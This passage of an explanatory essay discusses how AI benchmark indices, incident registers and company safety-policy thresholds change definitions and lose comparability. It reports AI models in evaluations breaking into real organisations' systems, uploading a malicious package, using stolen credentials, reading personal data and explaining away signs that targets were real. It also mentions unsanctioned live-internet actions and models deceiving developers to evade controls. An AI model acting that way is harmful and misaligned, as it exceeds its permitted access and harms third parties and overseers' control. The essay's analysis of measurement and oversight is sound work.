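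Lewis argues that even the gaps are partly a product of the formula. If $a_b$ is 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit and going from 27% to 88% counts as three, because of the logistic curve's shape. Other curves can fit the scores just as well and would give different gaps, though the choice of curve hardly affects the order of the models. The index also has less data than human tests do. It covers about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, and most models have taken only a minority of the benchmarks, while a human test may have hundreds of questions that thousands of people have answered.

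These problems matter for the claim that AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks) and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Lewis offers another explanation. Benchmarks released since 2024 have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, and many test the kind of reasoning the new models were built for. METR's suite similarly joins a set of short software tasks to a set of longer ones, and progress on it speeds up at about the point where the two sets meet.

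Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would look much the same, since reasoning models and reasoning benchmarks arrived together. But if the ECI and METR both contain the same kind of join, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A better check would track progress on tests whose content stayed the same. WeirdML, the only one of Epoch's four metrics that did not accelerate, is a single benchmark, which gives Lewis's explanation some support.

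### When to declare a break

A producer should declare a break in the series if nobody measured any case under both versions, because it then has no data for calculating a link. It should also declare a break if the metric now covers something different. For example, Anthropic's new test for influence operations includes kinds of help that the old one left out, and no linking factor can recover how earlier models would have responded to requests they never received.

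A large or unstable ratio between two series is another warning that they may measure different things. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from the ECI with the length of task that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. Naam concludes that the charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do on real research. That is true if people read them as measures of real research, but the two sets of figures describe different work. METR says that its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and that models do much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Because the ratio keeps changing, dividing METR's figures by 33 would not turn them into a measure of real research.

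Two metrics can also diverge without either being wrong. OpenAI's data on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, recently departed from their earlier trend, while the ECI and METR's composite index, the MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. If so, a conversion factor calculated from one group of models would be wrong for another.

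When a change in definition breaks a series, the producer can end the old line, start a new one, and show both for the period when they overlap, with growth rates calculated from the same models. For Time Horizon 1 and 1.1, that would mean two lines from 2023 to 2025, with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the old line only. Readers would see that the lines cross and that the newer one is steeper, which they can't see from the stitched trend of 196 days.

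## Keeping AI incident counts comparable

A developer can give an old model a new test but can't rerun last year's accidents, so incident counts are harder to link across definitions than test scores. They are also easier to shift than test scores, which depend on the model and the test. An incident count depends on which events qualify, who has to report them, how hard people look for them, how closely the press follows AI and how much people use it.

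Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from media reports, rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The count for the first ten months of 2025 was already higher than the 2024 total. AI may well have done more harm each year, but more people were also using it and more journalists were writing about its failures. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which also relies on news reports, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither figure measures whether AI has become more dangerous per hour of use.

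### What each register counts

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They don't decide whether an allegation is true. Each event normally gets one record, to which editors attach every article about it. A near harm qualifies if something independent of the AI system prevented the damage. For example, a dangerous robot counts if a worker cuts the power in time, but usually not if it detects its own fault and shuts down. Editors normally exclude forecasts, routine outages and errors that occur only in testing.

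The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls an event an incident if an AI system led to actual harm and a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. Software finds both in the news. The hazard category is very broad. On 1 December 2026 it included a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a worldwide collapse in asset prices and a plan to launch an AI data centre into orbit. The database's editors would reject both because nothing had happened yet. They would normally also reject a service outage like the one in the OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026).

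EU law sets a higher bar. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses don't qualify. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models adds reporting deadlines. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days.

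California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share a definition that is narrower still. The text from the New York State Senate lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm: a death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth kind requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation and discrimination.

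### Duties and totals in December 2026

| Register or law | Who reports, and how fast | Status | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit a report; editors decide | Running | Record numbers have passed 1,600 |
| OECD monitor | Nobody; software reads the news | Running | About 19,533 incidents and hazards |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers, without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | In force since August 2025 | No duty to publish one |
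| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers of the systems, normally within 15 days | EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for these systems to December 2027 or later | None |
| California, SB 53 | Developers, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force since January 2026 | First report due 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers, within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Starts 1 January 2027 | First report due in 2028 |

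The OECD's total is more than ten times the database's, probably because the OECD includes hazards and uses software, which works faster than the database's editors. The numbers assigned to the database's records are only a rough guide to its size, since editors merge duplicates. Illinois has enacted a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Developers and members of the public can report AI incidents to California through a portal described on the state Office of Emergency Services' page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page doesn't list the number of reports. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, so outsiders won't be able to reclassify them under another definition.

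The annual figure will also depend on how fast the office works. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, each annual report covers incidents the office has reviewed since the previous one. If staff fall behind, the number drops, and it rises again when they catch up. New York's law has the same wording. Both states could avoid this problem by also publishing how many reports they received and when the incidents happened.

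California may change what it counts soon after it publishes its first figure. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that the governor ordered state agencies in September 2026 to recommend expanded incident reporting. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. If the reporting duty expands in 2027, the second annual figure will not be comparable with the first unless the office classifies some reports under both the old and new rules.

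### Counting the Claude test incidents

One set of events shows how much these definitions differ. In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice machine to find hidden information. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environment of Irregular, a testing partner, had left the connection open.

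In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

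On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Infosecurity Magazine reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had found a password on a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

There was one testing partner and one kind of misconfiguration, so this could be a single event. It could also be four, one for each model, or seven, one for each run. Someone counting affected machines would get more than fifteen. The registers differ as well:

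| Register or law | Entries for the four incidents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 4 | Different models and targets; the four Opus 4.7 runs share a record |
| OECD monitor | At least 2 | Each covers the three July incidents together |
| EU code of practice | 0 to 4 | Depends on whether each breach was serious |
| California | Almost certainly 0 | No deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, and no sign that Claude deceived Anthropic to evade its controls |
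| New York | 0 | Same definition, and the duty had not begun |

The OECD monitor's first entry on the break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), lists harm to rights and reputation. A month later the monitor added a second entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which lists economic and reputational harm. The total therefore counts the same break-ins twice, under partly different harm types. Another entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), covers a company report that cites the break-ins again.

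The EU case is the hardest to classify. Opus 4.7 downloaded user data, which may breach data protection law, and EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. All four break-ins also resemble the cyberattacks that the code mentions. But whether an incident is "serious" is a matter of judgement, and the public can't see whether Anthropic filed a report or how the Commission classified it.

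All four were break-ins, so they don't test the rules on near misses, but a separate case does. In late July, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing them. The institute detected and contained the activity, and nobody identified any real-world harm. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) covers all 19 actions in one record, while Anthropic's seven runs produced four records. Both groupings are reasonable, so the number of records is a poor measure of how often models misbehave.

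The count also depended on Anthropic's decision to look for incidents. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. A developer that never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to report, so more diligent recording can make a developer look worse, as it can for police forces that record crime.

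### Comparability ratios

Health statisticians have a good method for handling a change of rules. They assign each death one underlying cause, using the International Classification of Diseases, which the World Health Organization revises every decade or two. The United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth for deaths from 1999 onwards. To measure the effect, Anderson and colleagues at the National Center for Health Statistics, in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD-9 and ICD-10* (2001), used about 1.85 million deaths from 1996 that staff had classified under both revisions. For each cause, they divided the deaths assigned to it under the new rules by those assigned to it under the old ones. The result, called a comparability ratio, works like the linking factor for test scores:

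| Cause of death | Comparability ratio |
|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.554 |
| Kidney disease | 1.232 |
| Stroke | 1.059 |
| Cancer | 1.007 |
| Heart disease | 0.986 |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.698 |

Pneumonia often kills people who are already ill with something else. Under the new rules, coders more often chose the earlier illness as the underlying cause. Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from about 92,000 in 1998 to 64,000 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio for those causes, 0.698, also gives about 64,000, so the new rules explain almost all of the fall. Recorded Alzheimer's deaths nearly doubled, from about 22,700 to 44,500. Applying the Alzheimer's ratio raises the 1998 figure to about 35,300, which leaves an increase of 26% that the new rules don't explain.

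An AI register can do the same. Suppose it received 1,000 reports in 2026 and counted 400 incidents. For 2027 it adopts a rule that includes near misses but demands stronger evidence. Staff pick 200 of the 2026 reports at random and classify each one under both rules:

| | Incident under new rule | Not an incident under new rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident under old rule | 75 | 5 | 80 |
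| Not an incident under old rule | 45 | 75 | 120 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The ratio is 120 ÷ 80, or 1.5, so the new rule would have given about 600 incidents in 2026. If the register counts 630 in 2027, the comparable increase is 5%. A reader who compared 630 with the published 400 would see an increase of 58%.

The sample has to include rejected reports. If staff re-examined only the 80 accepted ones, they would find that 75 still qualified, a ratio of 0.94, and conclude that the new rule was slightly stricter, when it actually raises the count by half. If rejected reports have been deleted, staff can't measure how much a broader definition changes the count.

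With only 200 reports, chance matters too. The approximate 95% range for the ratio is

$$1.5 \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{(5+45)/(80\times120)}} \approx 1.30 \text{ to } 1.73$$

The comparable figure for 2026 could therefore be anywhere from about 520 to 690, so the change from 2026 to 2027 could be anything from a 21% rise to a 9% fall. A larger sample would narrow the range, and this register could reclassify all 1,000 reports if it had the staff.

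A single ratio also depends on the mix of incidents. Suppose the 80 old-rule incidents were 60 deepfakes and 20 agent failures, and the new rule raises those counts to 66 and 54, for an overall ratio of 1.5. If the next year's old-rule count were 40 of each and the ratio for each type stayed the same, the new-rule counts would be 44 and 108, and the overall ratio would be 1.9. The register should publish a ratio for each main type of harm, as the health statisticians did for each cause of death. A new rule for AI incidents can also change the total, whereas the total number of deaths stayed the same because every death gets a cause under either revision.

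People applying the same rule can also disagree. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, argue that some uncertainty about the facts of an incident is unavoidable. The same editors should apply both the old rule and the new one, because otherwise the ratio between the two counts will also reflect differences in how the editors judge incidents.

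The AI Incident Database could try this with version 2 of its guide, from October 2026, which clarifies that a campaign and one of the events within it can each have a record. The same facts could therefore produce more records than before. Atherton and McGregor list this among the changes, which is good practice, but they don't estimate its effect. Editors could estimate the effect by applying both versions to a few hundred submissions from 2025.

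### When software does the classifying

The OECD's monitor relied on older machine-learning techniques until November 2024 and has used OpenAI's language models since. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small model filters out irrelevant events and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The software then labels each article about an event separately and gives the event the most common label. The OECD is reclassifying entries from before November 2024 by the same method. This is the right remedy, but the series will mix results from two classifiers until the reclassification is finished.

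A small change in such a classifier can change the incident count a lot, because most AI news involves no incident. The monitor examines about 1,000 events a day. Suppose that eight are real incidents or hazards and that the software finds all of them. If it also wrongly accepts 0.2% of the others, it reports about ten a day. If a new version wrongly accepts 0.5%, it reports about 13, and the count rises by about 30% even though the number of real incidents and hazards is the same. The OECD's description of the monitor gives two different daily averages, around 10 and around 30, without explaining the difference.

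The software can also make errors when it groups articles into events. It adds articles to an event for up to four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to treat later ones as a separate event, so an incident with a long investigation can be counted several times. On 1 December 2026 the monitor had one entry for an AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks and another that combined what appears to be the same attack with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network.

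A fixed sample of past events would show how changing the classifier affects the incident count. The OECD could have people label several hundred events, run every new version of the software on them and publish the comparability ratio. It would have to save the text of the articles, because web pages disappear, and run the old and new versions on the same sample before the supplier withdraws the old model.

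### Late reports and changed verdicts

A table of AI break-ins for the first half of 2026, published on 1 July, would have included none of Anthropic's. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it in August and disclosed it in September. Recent periods nearly always look safer than they were, because people have had less time to discover what went wrong. A fair comparison between years uses the incidents known after the same delay, for example 2025 incidents known by January 2026 and 2026 incidents known by January 2027. This requires the register to keep its old tables.

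It also requires at least two dates for each incident, the date it happened and the date it became public. Anthropic's first disclosure gave no exact dates, so the AI Incident Database used the day of disclosure, 30 July, according to an editor's note in its *Incident 1627* (2026). The database lists the fourth incident under September, although Anthropic dates it to January. All four incidents are still counted in the right year, but a December incident disclosed in January could be counted in the wrong one.

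An investigation can change how incidents are classified without changing how many there are. In July, Anthropic judged its three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, mainly blaming the test environment. In September, it called the models' behaviour misaligned, concluding that they had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A count of alignment failures would have risen from zero to at least three between the two reports. This is a revision, because new evidence, not a new definition, changed the count. METR's separate investigation could lead to another revision.

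New York's law allows but does not require developers to file an amended report when they learn more. Developers have only 72 hours to file the first report, so many early classifications will probably be wrong. The state could ask for a final classification once the investigation ends, attach it to the original report and publish how many cases changed category.

### Choosing a denominator

Aviation safety looks very different once statisticians allow for traffic. Deaths have fallen 81-fold since 1970 per passenger mile, as the AI Incident Database points out. AI has no agreed equivalent of the passenger mile, and the choice can reverse a trend. Suppose that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, caused 40 incidents one year and 90 the next:

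| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 40 | 90 |
| Users | 10 million | 12 million |
| Hours of agent work | 20 million | 90 million |
| Incidents per million users | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Incidents per million hours | 2.0 | 1.0 |

An average user faced almost twice the risk, even though each hour of agent work became half as risky, because people gave agents far more to do. Hours of work are a better measure for agents than user numbers, but agents also get faster, so an hour of their work in 2027 may include many more actions than one in 2026. Recording completed tasks as well would show this. The number of decisions would be a better measure for a faulty hiring system, and the number of deployments for harm caused by installing a system badly.

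The denominator should also include only activity that could have led to the incident. In its July search, Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 4 in 100,000. It later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, which included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the total was seven. Dividing seven by 481 million gives a rate almost 3,000 times lower. Anthropic widened the search to find missed cases and didn't present the result as a rate, but a company that wanted a reassuring number could calculate one this way.

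The OECD divides the number of incidents by the total volume of AI news, which measures media attention rather than how much AI is used. A wave of articles about AI share prices would lower that rate even if no harm had been prevented. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) compares 14 themes by their share of coverage, and a theme's share can fall while the harm it covers grows. Developers have much better data on use. Regulators could ask them to report monthly hours of agent work along with their incidents, then publish only the industry total to protect commercial secrets.

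### A narrow core and a broad count

Incident counts based on a narrow, fixed definition are easy to compare over time, but they leave out new kinds of harm. Editors who wrote a fixed list in 2020 would probably not have thought of a model uploading malicious software during a test. The AI Incident Database deliberately uses adaptive criteria, which expand as new cases arrive. This makes it more useful for learning how AI fails than for measuring whether failures have become more frequent.

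Definitions can also be too narrow to show a trend. California's first annual report may well contain no critical safety incidents. If incidents occur independently, a year with none is still consistent with an average of up to three a year, because at that rate about 5% of years would have none ($e^{-3} \approx 0.05$). A second year with none would tell readers little about whether the risk had changed. Rare catastrophes need their own register, but people who want an early warning also need to count events that happen more often.

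A register could serve both purposes by collecting a broad range of incidents and marking a core set among them. One possible rule for the core set is "an AI agent gained access to a computer system without its owner's permission". All four Claude incidents would count, whether or not the model thought it was in a simulation. The rule doesn't mention intent, alignment or severity, which investigators may reassess later. Editors would keep this rule unchanged for several years, but could still add new kinds of harm to the broad count.

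If facts were collected in a standard form, researchers could later correct a mistaken choice of core. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. If registers recorded what happened, to whom, and which system was involved, researchers could apply a new definition to old cases without rereading every article. A shared identifier for each incident would also help, because the same incident may soon be reported to authorities in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany, and adding the three totals would count it three times.

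Once companies know which incidents the headline core count includes, they have a reason to describe borderline cases as something else. The broad count provides a partial check on this. If core incidents fall while similar incidents just outside the definition rise, editors should look at how companies are classifying incidents.

### An annual incident table

The table below continues the invented register above. Rule 1.0 is the old definition, and rule 2.0 is the new one, which took effect on 1 January 2027.

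| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Backlog: reports not yet classified | 0 | 350 |
| Incidents, rule 1.0 | 400 | 420, estimated from a sample |
| Incidents, rule 2.0 | 600, estimated from a sample (range 520–690) | 630 |
| Incidents, rule 2.0, including those expected from the backlog | 600 | 840 |
| Late incidents added since the year's first table | 20 | Not yet known |
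| Incidents moved to another category after investigation | 15 | 10 |
| Core incidents, same rule in both years | 24 | 36 |
| Exposure: hours of agent work | 200 million | 400 million |
| Incidents per million hours, rule 2.0, including backlog | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Core incidents per million hours | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Under rule 2.0, 60% of classified reports were incidents, so the 350 reports in the backlog should add about 210 incidents. The comparable increase is then 40%, much more than the 5% calculated from classified reports alone and less than the 58% between the two headline figures. Late reports will probably raise the 2027 figure slightly.

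Agents worked twice as many hours in 2027, so the rate per hour fell by 30%. Editors classify core incidents first, so the core count has no backlog. It also rose, by 50%, while its rate per hour fell by 25%. A regulator deciding how many investigators to hire should plan for 840 incidents, while a company deciding whether to let an agent work overnight will learn more from the rate per hour.

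## Tracking changes to the thresholds in company safety policies

A capability threshold is meant to trigger action before harm happens, unlike an incident count, which records it afterward. The developer tests a new model for a dangerous ability, compares the result with a threshold set in advance, and adds safeguards if the model has crossed it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with frontier safety policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

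### Four ways to change the outcome

A threshold is a metric with two values, crossed and not crossed. The value depends on the model, the test and where the company sets the line, and the consequences depend on the safeguards attached to the threshold. A change to the model, test, line or safeguards can determine how a company releases a model.

Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of laboratory planning tasks. A model with a 30% chance of completing each task falls below that threshold. If the testers allow three independent attempts at each task and count the best one, the model completes about $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$ of the tasks and exceeds the threshold. The developer could then raise the threshold to 70%, which would put the model back below it, or keep the threshold at 50% and require fewer safeguards. Raising a capability threshold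 loosens a policy, but it is easy to mistake for tightening it.

In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its own safety policy during the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, replaced an autonomy test named in the policy, left basic techniques such as repeated attempts out of some tests, and failed to design one set of tests around a required safety margin. The lapses were small, and the company disclosed them voluntarily. But in three of the four cases, it responded partly by rewriting the rule it had not met. For example, it extended the three-month deadline to six months.

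Safeguards can also weaken in practice while the policy's text stays the same. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the chats ran without the filters over eleven months. Readers know this because Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report.

Most companies define their thresholds in words instead of numbers. Microsoft says qualitative thresholds let it adapt while the science is young. Whether a model crosses such a threshold depends largely on the baseline the company chooses. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons suggests a baseline of a world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from shifting as models improve. If a company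 compared each model with whatever was already on the market, every release might add only a little, and none would cross the threshold.

### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic published the first policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers nine versions, five of which took effect between February and July 2026.

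| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | An argument that the model is far from the line replaces fixed tests; a threshold for AI research is added; the ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers stronger safeguards by itself |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | The AI research threshold is split in two; the promise to define the next level in advance is dropped |
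| 2.2 | May 2025 | The security standard excludes more kinds of insider |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite; the implied promise to pause is dropped |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The AI research threshold is reworded |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | An oversight trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is rewritten |
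| 3.4 | July 2026 | The AI research threshold is rewritten |

Anthropic's updates page links to every version of its safety policy up to 3.2, which is a better public record than most AI metrics have. But it offers marked-up comparisons only for 2.2, 3.1 and 3.2, and not for the two rewrites, where readers most need help finding what was removed.

### The promise to define the next level

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Existing models were at ASL-2, and the company promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This was useful because a company that sets a threshold before any of its models is near it does not yet know which product the threshold will delay.

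Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1 of its policy. It wrote in the changelog that keeping the promise "would add unnecessary complexity" because capability thresholds don't come in neat levels. Instead, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. Seven weeks later, on 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

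Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of abandoning the promise without clearly telling anyone. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and said the company had a defined process for updates, in which the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company accountable. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching those thresholds, and that these were still missing.

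Anthropic's reply rebuts the charge that it hid the change, since it disclosed the change plainly in the changelog. The complaint that it made the change quietly is fairer. Its updates page announced the new promise to reconsider the list without mentioning the old promise it replaced, so someone who read only the summary would have thought that Anthropic had just added a commitment. Board approval doesn't answer that complaint, because it shows only that senior people agreed to the change, and they were responsible for the company whose product was waiting.

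The idea remains in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

### Eight days before the safeguards took effect

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders outside its scope were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, eight days before Anthropic activated the standard, version 2.2 of its safety policy widened the exclusion to "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". Sophisticated insiders include employees with access to systems that process model weights.

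Anthropic called the change minor. It said the biological threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a technique for defeating the filters than from theft. Few employees could steal a model, so Anthropic thought they hardly affected the risk. For models that automate research, the company was more worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

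Critics replied that nobody outside knew how many employees had this access, and that organised criminals often break into a company by compromising someone who works there. A stolen model could also spread widely, whatever the thief first wanted it for. The timing also suggested to them that the protections already in place did not meet the old standard, since otherwise Anthropic would have had little reason to change it that week. Anthropic may have had a good reason. For example, it could have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up. Outsiders cannot tell. The company's argument about biological misuse is reasonable, but it would have been far more persuasive six months earlier.

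### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that sentence. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Security strong enough to resist theft by hostile states, previously a commitment, is now one of those recommendations. The company argues that if it stopped development while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

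The rewrite also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks, along with references to cyber operations. The new policy does not explain why, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research blog of GovAI, an AI governance institute. The analysis compares the old commitments with the new ones, which Anthropic's own changelog does not do for this version.

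Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. They later came to view the decision more favourably. The promise had always had an escape clause, which in the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and offered something else. Williams and Freund prefer the last option because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice.

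They also describe how the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt, so Anthropic had a reason to find that its models had not crossed one. A government faces the same pressure when a deficit above 3% brings penalties.

I find no fault with this reasoning in general, but it works only if readers can rely on what replaced the promise.

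Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It sets the goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. People who took the old promise as binding have reason to trust the new ones less, as Williams and Freund acknowledge.

### The line for automated research

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed most often. Anthropic worries about this capability because faster research could make every other danger arrive sooner.

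| Date | The line |
|---|---|
| March 2025, lower line | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" |
| March 2025, upper line | "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| February 2026 | "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| April 2026 | The same idea, with a note that "progress" means the models' capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
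| July 2026 | "observe or expect double the rate of progress", compared with the fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic had by then published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway, so the public still had the analysis for that model, but no longer had the rule that required one.

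The April rewording looks like a detail. Anthropic said that it did not significantly change the substance, though the changelog concedes "some substantive changes". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a calculation that shows how far apart the two readings are. Better models come from more computing power and from better methods, so doubling overall progress through methods alone means finding improvements perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $E$. If the two matter equally,

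$$\text{speed of finding improvements} \propto \sqrt{L \times E}$$

If $E$ is unchanged, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to very roughly ten, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. A company that used the productivity reading would reach the threshold when labour became twice as productive, long before one that used the capabilities reading.

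The July version also settled whether AI tools can meet the threshold by merely offsetting a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to normal. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, yet models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this does not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The reason is coherent, and the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the new wording took effect on 8 July, and the next risk report assessed the company's models as of 15 July, a week later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does list the change near the beginning.

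### A factor of 1.97

In the public version of that report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

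METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold, so the public report understated how close the company was to it.

In the policy's own example, a factor of 1.97 is barely different from 2. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or $9^2 = 81$-fold, while a factor of 1.97 gives about 76-fold. The plausible range around METR's later estimate, 1.3 to 3, corresponds to improvements of 17-fold to 729-fold. A measurement that uncertain can't show which side of the threshold a company is on. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible best guess, but it was misleading as a firm conclusion.

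The acceleration figure also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that an Anthropic system card had put it at about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. Bot Mutiny gives METR's 95% range for the 1.9 figure as 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The policy requires only that it be plausible that AI contributed substantially, so there is little left to dispute about whether that condition is met.

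### Crossing a line on expected progress

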